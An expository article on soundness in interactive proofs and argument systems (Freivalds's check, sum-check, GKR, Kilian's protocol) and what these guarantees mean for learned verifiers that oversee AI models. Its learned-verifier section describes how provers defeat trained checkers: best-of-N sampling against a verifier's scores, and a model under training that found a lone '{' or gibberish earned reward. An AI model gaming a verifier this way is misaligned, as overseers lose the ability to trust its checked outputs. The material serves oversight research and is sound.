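# Soundness against unbounded and efficient provers as a model for learned verifiers

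## Provers, verifiers and what soundness promises

In computer science, a proof system is a procedure for deciding whether to believe a statement. One party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that the statement is true. The verifier is trusted but has limited computing power, while the prover may have far more and may be lying. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced interactive proof systems, in which the two parties exchange messages and the verifier makes random choices. The verifier tolerates a small chance of error in return for doing much less work.

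AI safety researchers took up the idea in 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two AI models in front of a human judge. Overseeing a capable model is much like checking an untrusted prover, because a person or a smaller model has to decide whether to accept work that it could not have produced and lacks the resources to check line by line. The checker is now often a trained model itself, and it is much less clear what the classical guarantees mean in that case.

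### Checking a rented computer

Thaler's (2022) textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* explains the basic notions using the example of a business that rents computing power from a cloud provider. The business sends the provider its data, asks it to run a program on the data, and gets back an answer that the business cannot recompute. The provider may have lost some of the data or suffered a fault, or it may be cheating.

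Suppose the provider is asked to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and returns a table C. Redoing the multiplication by the schoolbook method takes a billion small multiplications. A check that Freivalds published in 1977 takes about three million. The business fixes a prime number p of about a billion and does all arithmetic keeping only remainders after division by p. The business then draws a random number r below p, forms the list x = (r, r², …, r¹⁰⁰⁰), and compares Cx with A(Bx). If C is right, the two results always agree. If even one entry of C is wrong, they agree only when r is a root of a particular nonzero polynomial of degree at most 1,000, which has at most 1,000 roots. A wrong table therefore passes with probability at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million.

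In this example, the provider is the prover, the business is the verifier, and the statement is "C equals A times B". **Completeness** means that an honest prover can get true statements accepted, and here it always does. **Soundness** means that, whatever a cheating prover does, the verifier accepts a false statement with at most a small probability, called the soundness error.

The calculation does not depend on the provider's computing power, so a provider with unlimited power faces the same 1,000 roots out of a billion. But the provider must not learn r before it commits to C, because then it could alter two entries in a row so that the errors cancel at r. Thaler calls this the element of surprise. It also means that a transcript of the exchange is not convincing evidence for anyone else, since an outsider cannot tell whether the provider knew r beforehand.

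Fresh randomness also makes the error easy to reduce. In *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldreich (2017) requires only that a verifier reject false statements at least half the time, because k repetitions reduce the error to 2⁻ᵏ.

### The two conditions

Write V for the verifier, x for a statement, and P\* for any strategy that a cheating prover might follow. A protocol has **statistical soundness** with error s if, for every false statement x and every prover P\*,

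$$\Pr\big[\,V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after interacting with } P^*\,\big] \le s .$$

"Every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power. A protocol that meets this condition is an interactive proof.

**Computational soundness** covers fewer provers. In the form that *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) uses, the condition is that for every polynomial-time prover P\* there is a negligible function μ such that, for every value of a security parameter λ and every false x,

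$$\Pr\big[\,V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after interacting with } P^*\,\big] \le s + \mu(\lambda) .$$

A protocol with only this weaker property is an argument system. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) gives both definitions, which differ only in the class of cheating provers they consider.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 10³⁰. The definition describes how running time grows with input length, so a single figure in seconds or dollars is neither polynomial nor non-polynomial.

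The honest parties choose the security parameter λ, which is often the length of a cryptographic key in bits. A function of λ is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. For example, 2⁻λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. Cryptographers require a cheater's chance of success to be negligible because a polynomial-time cheater can try polynomially many times, and a negligible chance multiplied by a polynomial number of tries is still negligible. Even someone who guesses 2⁶⁰ different 128-bit keys finds the right one with probability only 2⁻⁶⁸.

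In an argument system, convincing "proofs" of false statements may well exist, but soundness guarantees that no efficient prover can find them. Finding one would usually require breaking some piece of cryptography, such as a hash commitment (a short fingerprint that ties the prover to its data). Nobody has proved that this is hard, so the guarantee rests on an assumption about what efficient algorithms cannot do, and it does not cover a prover that exceeds the assumed limit.

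Early interactive proofs often required an honest prover with enormous computing power, which made them impractical. In a **doubly efficient** protocol, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation it checks. This definition does not limit a cheating prover, so a doubly efficient protocol can be sound against unbounded provers or only against efficient ones. Goldreich stresses that the honest prover matters only for completeness, so limiting its running time improves the protocol, whereas limiting the cheating prover's running time weakens the soundness guarantee.

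All of this assumes that the verifier could, with enough time, work out the truth for itself by running a program. That isn't true for much of what people want from AI models. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a long legal contract in which human judgement decides whether each passage is correct. Nobody can write that judgement as a program, so the paper models it as an **oracle**, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. An oracle can also stand for an outside database such as the web. Answering queries takes a lot of time or money, so a protocol is useful to the extent that its verifier makes few of them.

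### Three questions to put to a soundness claim

Two soundness guarantees with the same error probability can differ in which statements they cover, which provers they hold against, and whose randomness that probability is taken over.

The soundness of Freivalds's check covers every wrong table and every provider, and the probability is over the random number r that the business draws. Argument systems can differ in more than the class of provers. In Chen and colleagues' definition, a set-up procedure first publishes random parameters, and the cheater reads them before choosing which false statement to argue for. The probability is then over the set-up as well as both parties' choices. Test-set accuracy, the figure people usually quote for a trained model, belongs in the same comparison.

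| | Statements | Provers | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical soundness | every false statement | every strategy | the verifier's own choices |
| Computational soundness | every false statement, sometimes one the cheater picks after set-up | polynomial-time strategies | the verifier's choices, the set-up and the prover's choices |
| Accuracy on a test set | those typical of the test set | whoever wrote the test arguments | the drawing of the test examples |

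### Verifiers that learn

A **learned verifier** is a model trained to act as the verifier, usually by scoring a written argument and accepting it if the score is above some threshold. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a typical use, in which a powerful model writes code to a specification and a weaker, trusted model must decide whether the code meets it. The verifier learns from correctly labelled examples, and nobody designs its questions by hand. The paper distinguishes two training goals, low average error over a distribution of inputs and low error on the worst input. Soundness concerns the second goal, which machine learning rarely pursues.

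*LeanPRM* (2026) is a recent example from mathematics. It trains verifiers on 10,634 proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, with labels for each step that come from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The trained verifiers read the prose directly, without Lean, and beat verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels on four of five benchmarks. However, the mistakes in the flawed training proofs all come from one model, Claude, and *LeanPRM* acknowledges that they may cover a narrower range of errors than a proof verifier ought to catch. A high score on similar proofs is therefore evidence about provers that make the same kinds of mistakes as Claude.

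A verifier's error rate can depend heavily on the prover. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a verifier working without a reference solution rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Optimising a prover against the verifier is an even harder test. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a trained verifier with strong results on fixed test data supplied the reward for training another model. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards had drifted far from the reference grades given by GPT-4o. The model being trained had found that a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish could get past the verifier.

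A cheater need not train anything, though. Take a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of false arguments when a model samples them independently. On a test set that looks respectable. Now let a prover sample 300 arguments for one false statement, score them all with the verifier, and submit the one with the best score. It fails only if every one of the 300 falls below the threshold, so its chance of success is

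$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95 .$$

At a 1% error rate, 69 samples give the prover an even chance of success. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of success with 300 samples to about 26%, but 3,000 samples bring it back to 95%. For any fixed error rate, a prover is likely to succeed once the number of samples reaches a few times the inverse of that rate, which is why the cryptographic definition requires a negligible error term. Restricting the prover to polynomial time doesn't help, because drawing 300 samples takes little compute and every reasonable definition of an efficient prover allows it. These calculations assume that the prover can see the scores, run its own copy of the verifier, or resubmit until something passes. With only one blind attempt, its chance of success at the original error rate is 1%.

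People do this all the time without any wish to deceive. Sampling many answers and keeping the one a verifier likes best is a standard way to get more out of a language model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a simple version in which the system submits a random one of the accepted answers. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample then passes with probability q = τp + f(1 − p), and the system submits a correct answer after N samples with probability

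$$\frac{\tau p}{q}\,\big(1-(1-q)^N\big) .$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one answer passes. When p is zero, the whole expression reduces to the calculation above, and any answer that passes is wrong. When p and f are both 1% and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the fraction in front is about one half. With enough samples, the system will then almost certainly submit an answer, and that answer will be wrong about half the time.

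In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed the effect on mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, and asked human experts to recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% to be false positives on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Problems that take more attempts are also harder, so the figures do not isolate the effect of searching, but they do show that an answer accepted after a long search deserves less trust than one accepted early.

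The 95% figure assumes that verifiers err independently, but real ones do not. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a collection of mathematics problems, each fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Whether a judge errs depends largely on the answer, so asking again or asking another judge reduces error much less than repeating Freivalds's check does, where every run uses a fresh r.

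Clustered errors can help or hinder a cheating prover. Suppose a verifier accepts every argument for one false statement in a hundred and rejects every argument for the others. Its average error is still 1%. If the false statement is picked at random, a prover that samples 300 arguments is no more likely to succeed than one that samples a single argument. A prover that can choose the statement, and knows which false ones the verifier accepts, succeeds every time. The error rate on the test set is 1% in both cases because it doesn't account for what the prover can choose.

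A guarantee for a learned verifier therefore has to specify which provers it covers. The classical choices are all provers or all polynomial-time provers, and neither clearly fits. The first includes a prover that can produce the most misleading string the verifier will accept, however hard that string is to find. The second excludes that prover only if the string is hard to find, and when the verifier is a neural network that reads prose, there may be no cryptosystem the prover would have to break to find it. The guarantee could instead limit the number of samples, access to the verifier's scores, or how long anyone may train against the verifier.

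## Proof systems that hold against every prover

Interactive proofs get their power from combining conversation with random choices by the verifier. Without the randomness, the prover could predict every question and write down the whole exchange beforehand, which would make it an ordinary proof. In Babai's version, the Arthur–Merlin game, Merlin, the prover, has unlimited computing power and sees each random choice as soon as Arthur, the verifier, makes it. It was unclear how much interaction and randomness together added until 1990, when Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol. Many later interactive proofs build on it, and its soundness argument is short enough to follow in full.

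### The sum-check protocol

The protocol lets a verifier check a prover's claim about the sum of a polynomial g's values over all 2ᵛ ways of setting its v variables to 0 or 1. All arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, such as the integers modulo a prime p.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁ in the first variable alone. If the prover is honest, g₁ is the sum of g over all 0/1 settings of the other variables.
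2. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is no higher than the degree of g in that variable, and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed total. It then draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to defend the value g₁(r₁).
3. The two repeat this for each remaining variable, with the earlier variables fixed at the numbers already drawn.
4. After the last round the verifier evaluates g once for itself, at the point (r₁, …, rᵥ), and accepts only if the result equals the value that the prover is then defending.

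Thaler's textbook works through the polynomial g = 2a³ + ac + bc, whose sum over a, b and c in {0, 1} is 12. In a field of 101 elements, an honest prover adds up g(a,0,0), g(a,0,1), g(a,1,0) and g(a,1,1) and sends 8a³ + 2a + 1. This polynomial equals 1 at a = 0 and 11 at a = 1, which add up to 12, so the verifier continues. If the verifier draws 2, where the polynomial equals 69, the prover must show that the sum of g(2,b,c) over b and c is 69.

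Now let a cheating prover claim 13. Its first polynomial has to give 13 when the verifier adds the values at 0 and 1, so the true polynomial won't do. It sends 8a³ + 3a + 1 instead, which passes. With the same random draws, the two runs go like this:

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 12 | 13 |
| Message in round 1 | 8a³ + 2a + 1 | 8a³ + 3a + 1 |
| Value to defend after the draw a = 2 | 69 | 71 |
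| Message in round 2 | 34 + b | 34 + 3b |
| Value to defend after the draw b = 3 | 37 | 43 |
| Message in round 3 | 16 + 5c | 16 + 11c |
| Value to defend after the draw c = 6 | 46 | 82 |
| Verifier's own value of g(2,3,6) | 46 | 46 |

Every message in the right-hand column passes the check on its sum. The verifier detects the false claim only at the end, when it computes g(2,3,6) and gets 46 instead of 82.

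The verifier saves little work with three variables, since it could add up the eight terms itself. But a sum over 60 variables has more than 10¹⁸ terms, and the verifier needs only 60 rounds and one evaluation of g to check it.

### Counting roots

How often does a false claim get through? The cheater's first polynomial adds up to 13 over 0 and 1 and the true one adds up to 12, so they are different polynomials. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, which has at most three roots. Unless r₁ happens to be one of those roots, the prover enters the second round with another false value to defend. The degree in b is 1, so at most one value of r₂ can rescue the prover there, and likewise at most one value of r₃ in the last round. A prover that none of the draws rescues reaches the final check with a wrong value for g(r₁, r₂, r₃), and the verifier rejects. The chance of success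 is therefore at most

$$\frac{3}{|F|}+\frac{1}{|F|}+\frac{1}{|F|}=\frac{5}{|F|}.$$

The bound is about 5% for the field of 101 elements and about 2 in 10¹⁸ for the field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. In general, its numerator is the sum of the degrees of g in each variable. Course notes from MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) give the simpler bound md/|F| for m variables of degree at most d, which would be 9/101 for the smaller field.

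As with Freivalds's check, the derivation relies on the order of events, not on any limit to the cheater's computing power. The prover sends each polynomial before it learns the random number at which the verifier will test it.

The cheater in the table played badly, because its first polynomial agreed with the true one only at a = 0. It could have added 51a(a − 2)(a − 3) to the true polynomial. This also raises the total by 1, since 51 × 2 = 102 leaves a remainder of 1, but it has roots at 0, 2 and 3. The draw a = 2 would then have rescued it. Left to defend the true value 69, it could have answered honestly from there on, and the verifier would have accepted 13. Nobody can do better than three roots in the first round and one in each of the others, so the best possible cheater succeeds with probability

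$$1-\frac{98}{101}\cdot\frac{100}{101}\cdot\frac{100}{101}\approx 4.9\%.$$

School algebra is enough to reach that figure, and unlimited computing power cannot raise it.

### From formulas to IP = PSPACE

The protocol matters mainly because many other problems can be turned into sums of a polynomial over zeros and ones, by a translation called arithmetisation. In a logical formula, arithmetisation replaces "y and z" with yz, "not y" with 1 − y, and "y or z" with y + z − yz. The resulting polynomial equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. For example, "(x or y) and not z" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − z), and its sum over zeros and ones is 3, the number of settings that make the formula true.

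Sum-check can therefore prove how many settings satisfy a formula, if the field has more elements than the formula has settings, so that the count does not wrap around. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings. The verifier checks the count in 100 rounds and then evaluates the polynomial once, gate by gate. If the proved count is zero, no setting satisfies the formula, and nobody knows how to give short written proofs of that in general.

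Also in 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. Each reduces to deciding whether a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …" is true. Arithmetisation turns "for every x" into the product f(0)f(1) and "there is an x" into 1 − (1 − f(0))(1 − f(1)). Each of these steps can double the degree in the other variables, and after 50 of them the prover's polynomials would be far too long to send. Alexander Shen simplified the proof by adding rounds between the steps that replace a polynomial f(x) with (1 − x)f(0) + xf(1), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but has degree 1 in x.

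Interactive proofs also cannot go beyond PSPACE, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. The upper bound holds because an algorithm can walk through the tree of all possible conversations between a given verifier and its prover, averaging over the verifier's random choices and taking the maximum over the prover's replies. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, and it finds the prover's best strategy. So although the definition of soundness allows provers of unlimited power, a prover that can solve PSPACE problems can cheat as well as any other. The proof of IP = PSPACE translates the whole computation into a polynomial, and the equality can fail when the computation has access to an oracle.

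### Honest provers without magic

The honest prover in these protocols needs unrealistic computing power, as Merlin does. For a computation that takes T steps and s units of memory, *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017) gives the running time of Shamir's prover as 2 to a power proportional to s·log T. Even for a polynomial-time computation that needs only logarithmic memory, the prover's running time grows like n^(log n), where n is the input size. With n equal to a million and constants ignored, that is about 10¹²⁰ steps.

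Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, reduced the honest prover's running time to polynomial. Their protocol, known as GKR, treats a computation as a layered circuit in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The circuit's size S is the number of gates, and its depth D is the number of layers. Depth measures how long the computation would take if all the gates in a layer ran at once.

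In a naive protocol, the verifier asks for the values of the two gates that feed the output, checks that they combine to the claimed result, picks one of the two at random, and repeats the process from that gate down to the input. If the claimed output is false, at least one of the two values must be false, but the verifier may pick a true one. In the worst case, it must pick the false value at every layer to catch the lie. For a circuit of depth D, this happens with probability only 2⁻ᴰ (MIT, *GKR Protocol*, 2026), or about one in a million at depth 20.

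The remedy is to encode each layer as a polynomial, so that a lie about even one gate changes the polynomial's value at most points. Suppose that a layer has four gates with labels (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one polynomial W(x,y) with degree at most 1 in each variable gives the value of each gate at its label. The verifier can also ask for W at other points, such as (17, 58). If the prover's version is wrong by 1 at the gate (1,1) and right at the other three, it differs from the true W by xy. In the field of 101 elements, xy is zero at only 2% of the points, so the prover's version is wrong at the other 98%.

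The Schwartz–Zippel lemma generalizes this to any number of variables, stating that a nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/|F|. For one variable, this follows from the root count used above. For more variables, the proof is by induction. Let k be the highest power of one variable, x, in the polynomial. The coefficient of xᵏ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by induction it vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. When it does not vanish, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x, which has at most k roots and is therefore zero with probability at most k/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

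GKR uses sum-check to get from one layer to the next. Number the layers from 0 at the output to D at the input, and write Wᵢ for the polynomial that encodes layer i. Let addᵢ(z,b,c) be the polynomial that equals 1 when gate z adds gates b and c of the next layer and 0 for all other labels, and define multᵢ in the same way for multiplication. Then, as Thaler shows,

$$W_i(z)=\sum_{b,c}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\big(W_{i+1}(b)+W_{i+1}(c)\big)+\mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,W_{i+1}(b)\,W_{i+1}(c)\Big],$$

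where b and c run over all gate labels in layer i + 1. If z is itself the label of a gate, a single term survives, and the formula says that the gate combines its two inputs correctly. The right-hand side is a sum over zeros and ones, so the prover can defend a claimed value of Wᵢ(z) by sum-check.

For its final check in that layer, the verifier needs the values of Wᵢ₊₁ at two random points b\* and c\*. It cannot compute these values without running the circuit, so it asks the prover for them. Verifying both separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so the prover sends a one-variable polynomial q that describes Wᵢ₊₁ along the line through b\* and c\*. The verifier checks that q gives the two claimed values, picks a random point on the line, and carries only the value there down to the next layer. At the bottom layer, the polynomial encodes the input, which the verifier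 has, so the verifier can evaluate it without the prover.

For an input of length n the costs are:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's running time | polynomial in S |
| Verifier's running time | about n + D, with D multiplied by a power of log S |
| Length of the messages | D multiplied by a power of log S |

Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler later reduced the prover's time to roughly S log S and were the first to implement such a system. For a circuit of about a million gates and depth 20, MIT's estimate for the whole proof is a few hundred field elements. Counting every message in the version described here gives at most about 3,000, or 24 kilobytes. Over the field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the errors of all the layers add up to less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

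The verifier's time grows with the circuit's depth, so the savings are large for computations that split into many parallel parts and disappear for those in which every step depends on the one before. The verifier also has to evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ without reading the whole circuit, which is possible when the wiring follows a regular pattern. For less regular circuits with a short description, Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover supply these values and prove them correct with a simpler version of the same protocol.

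The honest prover in GKR needs little computation, since it only runs the circuit and then computes some sums over the gates. The soundness proof still relies on counting roots, as it did for 2a³ + ac + bc, and reducing the honest prover's work adds no roots to any polynomial that a cheater could send.

### What the guarantee needs

Statistical soundness needs no assumption about the prover, but it does need several others, the first being that the computation has been stated exactly. The verifier finishes sum-check by evaluating g, and each layer of GKR by evaluating the circuit's wiring. The legal contract that Chen and colleagues consider rests on human judgement, so the verifier has no g to evaluate. If somebody replaces that judgement with a formula and gets it wrong, the protocol proves the wrong statement with the same small soundness error.

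The random draws must also be unpredictable. A prover that knows the verifier will draw a = 2 can add 67a + 68 to the true first polynomial. This raises the total from 12 to 13 and is zero at a = 2, so the false claim passes every time. Even partial knowledge helps a cheater. If the verifier drew each number from a known pool of only ten values, a cheater could add polynomials with roots in the pool and succeed up to 43% of the time, however large the field. The verifier can safely show the prover each draw after the corresponding message, since the polynomial is fixed by then, but it cannot safely reuse the draws. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a variant for irregular circuits in which the verifier prepares some secret values in advance, and they warn that using those values a second time destroys soundness, even on a different input.

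Finally, the verifier has to carry out every check exactly as specified. Without the final evaluation of g, the cheater in the table above would have won. The degree check matters just as much. A verifier that skipped it would accept a first message with 1 − (a − 1)¹⁰⁰ added to the true polynomial. In the field of 101 elements, this expression is 1 at a = 1 and 0 everywhere else, so adding it raises the total to 13 but leaves the polynomial's value unchanged at 100 of the 101 possible draws.

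A trained network in the verifier's place would do some of these checks approximately, and the damage would depend on which ones. If the network evaluated g wrongly at 1% of all points, this would add at most one percentage point to the soundness error, because the final check takes place at a random point that the prover does not control. But if the network wrongly approved 1% of the polynomials that fail the check on the sum, a prover with unlimited computing power would find one of these and send it. Self-proving models avoid this problem because only the prover is trained and the verifier is a fixed program. A learned verifier that reads an argument in prose faces the problem at every step, because the prover wrote all of the text that it judges.

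## Argument systems that hold only against efficient provers

The earliest argument systems were designed to keep secrets. In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) gave up soundness against unlimited provers in return for perfect secrecy. In their protocol, a prover, Peggy, knows a setting of the variables that makes a logical formula true, and she wants to convince a verifier, Vic, that she knows one without helping him find it. In each round Peggy takes a circuit for the formula, scrambles its truth tables by shuffling rows and flipping columns, and commits to every entry. Vic then tosses a coin. On heads she opens every entry, and Vic checks that she scrambled the right circuit. On tails she opens one row in each table, and Vic checks that the rows fit together into a computation that ends in "true". Without a satisfying setting she can prepare for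 heads or for tails but not for both, so she passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

That figure assumes that Peggy can't change an entry after committing to it. One way to commit uses powers modulo a prime. Take the prime 23 and the base 5, and let Vic pick the number 8. To commit to a 0, Peggy chooses a secret exponent r and sends 5ʳ. To commit to a 1, she sends 8 × 5ʳ. Later she opens the commitment by revealing r. Suppose she sends 11. This is 5⁹, so she can open it as a 0 by revealing 9. It is also 8 × 5³, so if she knew the exponent 3, she could open it as a 1 instead. But if she knew both exponents, she could subtract them to find that 8 = 5⁶, and 6 is the discrete logarithm of 8. With a prime of 600 digits, nobody knows how to compute discrete logarithms efficiently on an ordinary computer.

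11 can be opened both as a 0 and as a 1, and Peggy is bound only because she can't find the second opening. Vic learns nothing about her bit from seeing 11, however powerful his computer, because it is equally likely to come from either value.

Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed the name "argument" for such protocols and objected strongly to "pseudo-proof". Their definition was broader than today's and covered any protocol in which the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, such as that two provers cannot talk to each other. They also pointed out that, to cheat, the prover has to break the cryptography while the protocol is running, so a method that needs months on a supercomputer is no use. In protocols of the opposite design, which are sound against every prover but hide the secret only from efficient verifiers, the verifier could spend those months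 on the transcript and recover the secret.

Their protocol works for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose true statements have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP probably have no interactive proof with equally perfect secrecy.

### Kilian's protocol

In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that limiting a cheating prover's computing power also makes very short messages possible. His protocol combines probabilistically checkable proofs with Merkle tree commitments.

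A probabilistically checkable proof is a long string that a verifier can test by reading a few randomly chosen positions. Its construction spreads any error over much of the string, much as GKR's polynomials spread a false claim about one gate. If the verifier reads ten positions per test, and every possible string for a false statement fails at least half the time, then forty tests read 400 positions and reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

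The string has to be fixed before the verifier picks the positions. A prover that heard the positions first could make up 400 values that fit together. Sending the whole string would fix it, but for a string of 2³⁰ bits that means 134 megabytes. Kilian's prover sends a 32-byte fingerprint instead, using a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output. The protocol has four messages:

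1. The verifier draws a hash function at random from a family and sends it.
2. The prover writes the string, hashes neighbouring positions in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. It sends the root of this hash tree.
3. The verifier sends the random choices that determine which positions it wants to read.
4. The prover sends the values at those positions. With each value it sends the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, so that the verifier can recompute the root and compare.

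A tree over 2³⁰ positions has 30 levels, so each opening takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. All 400 openings come to about 384 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the string adds only one hash to each opening.

Verification is also fast. In the formulation of *The Hunting of the SNARK*, the verifier's time is polynomial in the security parameter, the length of the statement and the logarithm of t, where t is the time ordinary checking would take. Increasing t from a million steps to a trillion only doubles its logarithm. This bound holds even for the strictly sequential computations on which GKR's verifier saves no time. Chen and colleagues report a similar gain for computations that consult an oracle, where computational soundness reduces the number of rounds to a constant.

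### Turning a cheater into a collision finder

A collision is two different inputs with the same hash. A prover that could find collisions could build a tree whose root fits several strings, then choose among them after seeing the positions. The security proof shows the converse by a reduction, a construction that turns any prover that cheats often enough into an algorithm for finding collisions.

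The reduction starts with a program that convinces the verifier of a false statement noticeably more often than one time in a trillion. It runs the program until the program has sent the root, then saves the program's state. It supplies random positions, records what the program opens, restores the saved state, and repeats this with new positions. Anyone who has the cheating program can rewind it this way, though a real verifier cannot rewind a prover.

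After many runs, the reduction may have two valid openings of the same position with different values. It compares the two paths from the root downwards. Both start at the same root but end in different values, so at some level two different pairs of inputs must have the same hash, which is a collision.

A successful cheating program must sometimes open the same position in two ways. If it never did, the reduction could assemble its openings into a single string, and the proof verifier would accept this string about as often as the program succeeded. But the statement is false, so no string can pass that often.

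Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian’s Protocol*, give the tightest known version of this argument. For a cheater with running time t and a proof string of length ℓ, the chance of success is bounded by

$$\epsilon_{\text{arg}}(t)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{PCP}}+\epsilon_{\text{open}}(t')+\epsilon,\qquad t'=O\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\epsilon}\cdot t\right).$$

Here ε_PCP is the error of the underlying proof system (2⁻⁴⁰ in the example), ε_open(t′) is the best chance any algorithm running in time t′ has of opening a position in two ways, and ε is a tolerance the analyst chooses. A smaller tolerance requires more rewinding, so the collision finder runs about ℓ/ε times as long as the cheater.

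### Why proofs against every prover are longer

Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, showed that a protocol for NP in general is very unlikely to have messages as short as Kilian's and still hold against unlimited provers.

If the two parties in an interactive proof exchange c bits in total, the tree of possible conversations has at most about 2ᶜ⁺¹ branching points. An algorithm can sample the verifier's random choices and use the search behind the upper bound in IP = PSPACE to estimate the best prover's chance of success, in time exponential in c. That chance is high for a true statement and low for a false one, so the algorithm can tell them apart without a prover. If every problem in NP had an interactive proof in which c was only a power of log n, as it is in Kilian's protocol, then every problem in NP would have an algorithm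 only slightly slower than polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes.

The same search can't distinguish true statements from false ones in Kilian's protocol, because collisions exist and the best possible prover can use them to convince the verifier of false statements too. Unless NP is much easier than people think, any protocol with messages this short must have convincing "proofs" of false statements, so its soundness can depend only on how hard they are to find.

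If we count only the bits the prover sends, a single bit can sometimes prove a lot. Suppose the prover wants to show that two networks differ in structure. The verifier picks one at random, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. This method works only if the verifier keeps its random choices secret, and it doesn't seem to extend to the hardest problems in NP. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson showed in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (2002) that if a logarithmic number of prover bits were enough for those problems, there would be interactive proofs with only a few rounds that a formula has no satisfying setting. If the verifier also never rejected a true statement, there would be short written proofs that a formula has no satisfying setting, and complexity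 theorists don't expect either kind of proof to exist.

These results depend on conjectures about NP, so they are good evidence, but not proof, that requiring soundness only against efficient provers makes something possible that soundness against unbounded provers rules out.

### How many steps an attack takes

Asymptotic security, the version with polynomials and negligible functions, gives no guarantee for a hash of any particular length, such as 256 bits.

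Concrete security instead bounds a cheater's chance of success after a given number of steps. Someone who hashes t different inputs gets about t²/2 pairs of hashes, and if the hashes are 256 bits long, each pair matches by chance with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. A collision therefore becomes likely at around t = 2¹²⁸. Computing that many hashes at 10²¹ per second takes about 11 billion years. This attack works on every hash function with 256-bit output, and a badly designed one may have a faster attack.

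A protocol built on a hash is not necessarily as hard to break as the hash itself, because the reduction loses some security. Chiesa and colleagues compare the bound from rewinding with the bound for an idealised hash function, which the cheater can use only by requesting one output at a time. The following table applies their formulas to a 256-bit hash and a proof string of 2³⁰ positions, ignoring constant factors and ε_PCP.

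| Cheater's running time | Bound from rewinding | Bound with an ideal hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁰ steps | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻¹³⁶ |
| 2⁸⁰ steps | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻⁹⁶ |
| 2⁹⁸ steps | no guarantee | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| 2¹²⁸ steps | no guarantee | no guarantee |

No known attack does as well as the middle column permits. For attacks that take between 2⁹⁸ and 2¹²⁸ steps, confidence in the protocol comes from the absence of a known attack or from the idealised model. Chiesa and colleagues get better bounds by assuming that collisions are hard to find even for algorithms whose running time is limited only on average. They also show that a large improvement on their results would improve the analysis of Claus Schnorr's much simpler identification protocol, on which progress has stalled for years.

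### A collision that anyone could print

Kilian's verifier begins by drawing a hash function at random. Real software uses a fixed function such as SHA-256, but no fixed function that compresses its input can meet the standard definition of collision resistance. There are more 257-bit strings than 256-bit hashes, so two of those strings must have the same hash, and a program that just prints them is short and fast. An efficient collision finder exists for every fixed compressing function for the same reason. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, describes the difficulty as one of knowledge, since the program exists but nobody may be able to write it down.

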